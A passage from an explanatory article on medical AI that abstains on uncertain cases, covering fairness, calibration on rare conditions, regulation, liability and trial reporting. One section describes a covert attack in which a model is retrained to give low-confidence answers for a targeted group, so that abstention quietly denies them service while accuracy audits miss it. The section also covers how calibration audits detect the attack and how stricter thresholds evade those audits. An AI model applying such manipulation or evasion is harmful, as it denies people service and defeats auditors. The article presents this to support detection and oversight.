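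Abstention improved accuracy in every group when Jones and colleagues first trained models to be similarly accurate across groups without abstaining. This training requires a record of each patient's group, and a hospital may not know in advance which groups matter. The networks date from 2020, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain. Some results also point the other way. In the auditor simulation, for example, hiding some of a realistic model's predictions was often fairer than showing them all. A hospital has to measure error and abstention rates for each group, because it cannot infer either from the average.

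### Conditions that a threshold handles badly

The patients for whom a threshold works poorly may share a disease rather than a background. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. The most accurate standard model, MedFuse, combines chest X-rays with measurements from the patient's record. Its average area under the curve was 0.739 when it answered every case. The figure fell to 0.705 when averaged over different levels of abstention, although removing uncertain predictions should have raised it.

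When a disease is rare, a system can have a low error rate on the cases it answers and still detect no one who is ill, because the most uncertain patients are often the ones most likely to have the disease. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have it. A model gives 12 of them, along with 88 healthy patients, probabilities between 20% and 60%, and gives everyone else about 1%. If it withholds an answer for those 100 uncertain patients and says "no disease" for the other 900, it is wrong about only 8 of them, a selective risk (the error rate among answered cases) of 0.9%. That figure doesn't show that the model detected none of the 20 cases, though a clinician may still diagnose the 12 for whom it withheld an answer.

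Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to poor calibration. Averaged over the 25 conditions, MedFuse's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only 2.1 percentage points, but the gap was 49.2 points among patients who had the condition in question.

The second figure, 49.2, is less alarming than it looks, because even a perfectly calibrated model could have a large gap on this measure. If a model gives 200 patients a 30% probability of pneumonia and 60 of them have it, the gap is zero for the whole group but 70 points for those 60. The 49.2 therefore largely reflects the low probabilities the model gave to sick patients, which is a failure to distinguish them from healthy ones. Recalibrating the scores cannot fix that, and temperature scaling left the area under the curve with abstention unchanged at 0.705.

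The measure helps predict where abstention will go wrong. In MedFuse and two models with different designs, conditions with a larger gap among sick patients tended to have worse results with abstention. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised MedFuse's figure to 0.764, but the improvements for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. These results come from one collection of past intensive care records, so other tools may behave differently. A buyer should still ask for coverage and errors for each disease, split between patients who have it and patients who do not.

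### Abstention as a way to refuse service

An institution could also make a model abstain on people it does not want to serve. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group. Open refusals might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels these applicants "uncertain" and sends them into a review so slow that many give up. A clinic could do the same to patients whose treatment is expensive.

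Rabanser and colleagues showed that this is technically easy. They retrained models to keep giving the right answer for a chosen group, but with low confidence. With two possible answers, the model might be trained to give the right one 60% confidence, so a rule that requires 80% would withhold nearly all of that group's results. In a test on credit records, the chosen group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model was still right for 93.7% of them, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

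An auditor can detect the manipulation by checking calibration, because answers with a stated confidence of 60% are right far more than 60% of the time. In the proposed audit, the auditor supplies cases with known outcomes, and the company runs its model on them. The auditor then compares stated confidence with accuracy within each confidence range. The company also provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the results came from the model it had committed to, without revealing how the model works.

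For the small credit model, the proof took less than half a second per case on a laptop. For a network that reads photographs, Rabanser and colleagues put the time at 333 seconds per image. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 X-rays would take almost four days. The audit also does not work if the auditor's cases include too few people from the targeted group. A model can be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but does not prove intent. The main tests used artificial data, photographs, and income and credit records, but no medical data.

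An owner could also deny service without changing the model's confidence, by setting a stricter threshold for some patients or declaring them outside the intended use. A calibration audit would miss both practices. A hospital can look for them by storing every withheld answer and later checking how many would have been right. In the invented cohort, 140 of the 200 withheld answers (70%) would have been right. If the figure were 95% for one group of patients, someone should have to explain why the tool keeps withholding answers for that group.

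### Approval and responsibility

The FDA's authorization of IDx-DR shows that a device that sometimes gives no result can reach the market, though the trial's main sensitivity figure excluded people whose images were unusable. The main EU and US statutes do not explicitly require systems to abstain. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use and to let people oversee and override it. The Act does not specify that the accuracy figure must count patients who got no answer. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as the hypothetical pneumonia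 tool.

Approval at one abstention threshold is weak evidence that a system will work well at another. If a tool passed a trial in which it answered 80% of cases, and a hospital then loosened the threshold so that it answered 95%, nobody would have tested the additional answers in use. Regulators could treat the threshold as part of the device and ask for new evidence when it changes, as they might for a change to the model.

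Neither statute settles who is liable if a patient comes to harm after an abstention. The doctor is the obvious person to blame because she made the diagnosis, but the patient could argue that the tool should have answered, that its message was misleading, or that the hospital had nobody free to take the case. Liability will depend on national law and on the facts, which are easy to lose when the software produced no recommendation. The hospital should therefore record the reason for each abstention, the exact message, the software version, and when somebody took over.

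The log should also keep the withheld score, which could be awkward in court. It might show that the tool estimated a 48% chance of pneumonia an hour before a doctor sent the patient home. A hospital may want to delete such scores, but without them nobody can measure over-abstention or detect the misuse that Rabanser and colleagues describe.

### What a trial should report

Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, and 36 co-authors set out minimum criteria for reporting studies of diagnostic AI. A trial of a tool that abstains should report at least the following:

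- The number of patients enrolled, tested, answered and not answered, with patients who lack a reference diagnosis counted separately from abstentions.
- Positive, negative and withheld results, each divided by true diagnosis, with a separate row for every reason for abstaining.
- The risk–coverage curve, and the threshold that the researchers fixed before the trial began.
- Missed cases and false alarms, both among the tool's answers and for the whole pathway, compared with clinicians working without the tool.
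- The message that clinicians saw, who took over each withheld case, how long it took, and what treatment the patient received.
- Coverage and errors for each disease and each relevant group of patients, along with the share of withheld answers that would have been right.

The required size of a trial will often depend on how precisely it must measure error rates within patient groups. In the invented cohort, the tool gave an answer for 80 patients with sickle cell disease and was wrong for 26 of them, an error rate of 32.5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 43%. A trial of 1,000 patients could therefore establish that the tool serves this group badly, but not whether the threshold had raised or lowered the group's error rate from the original 30%.
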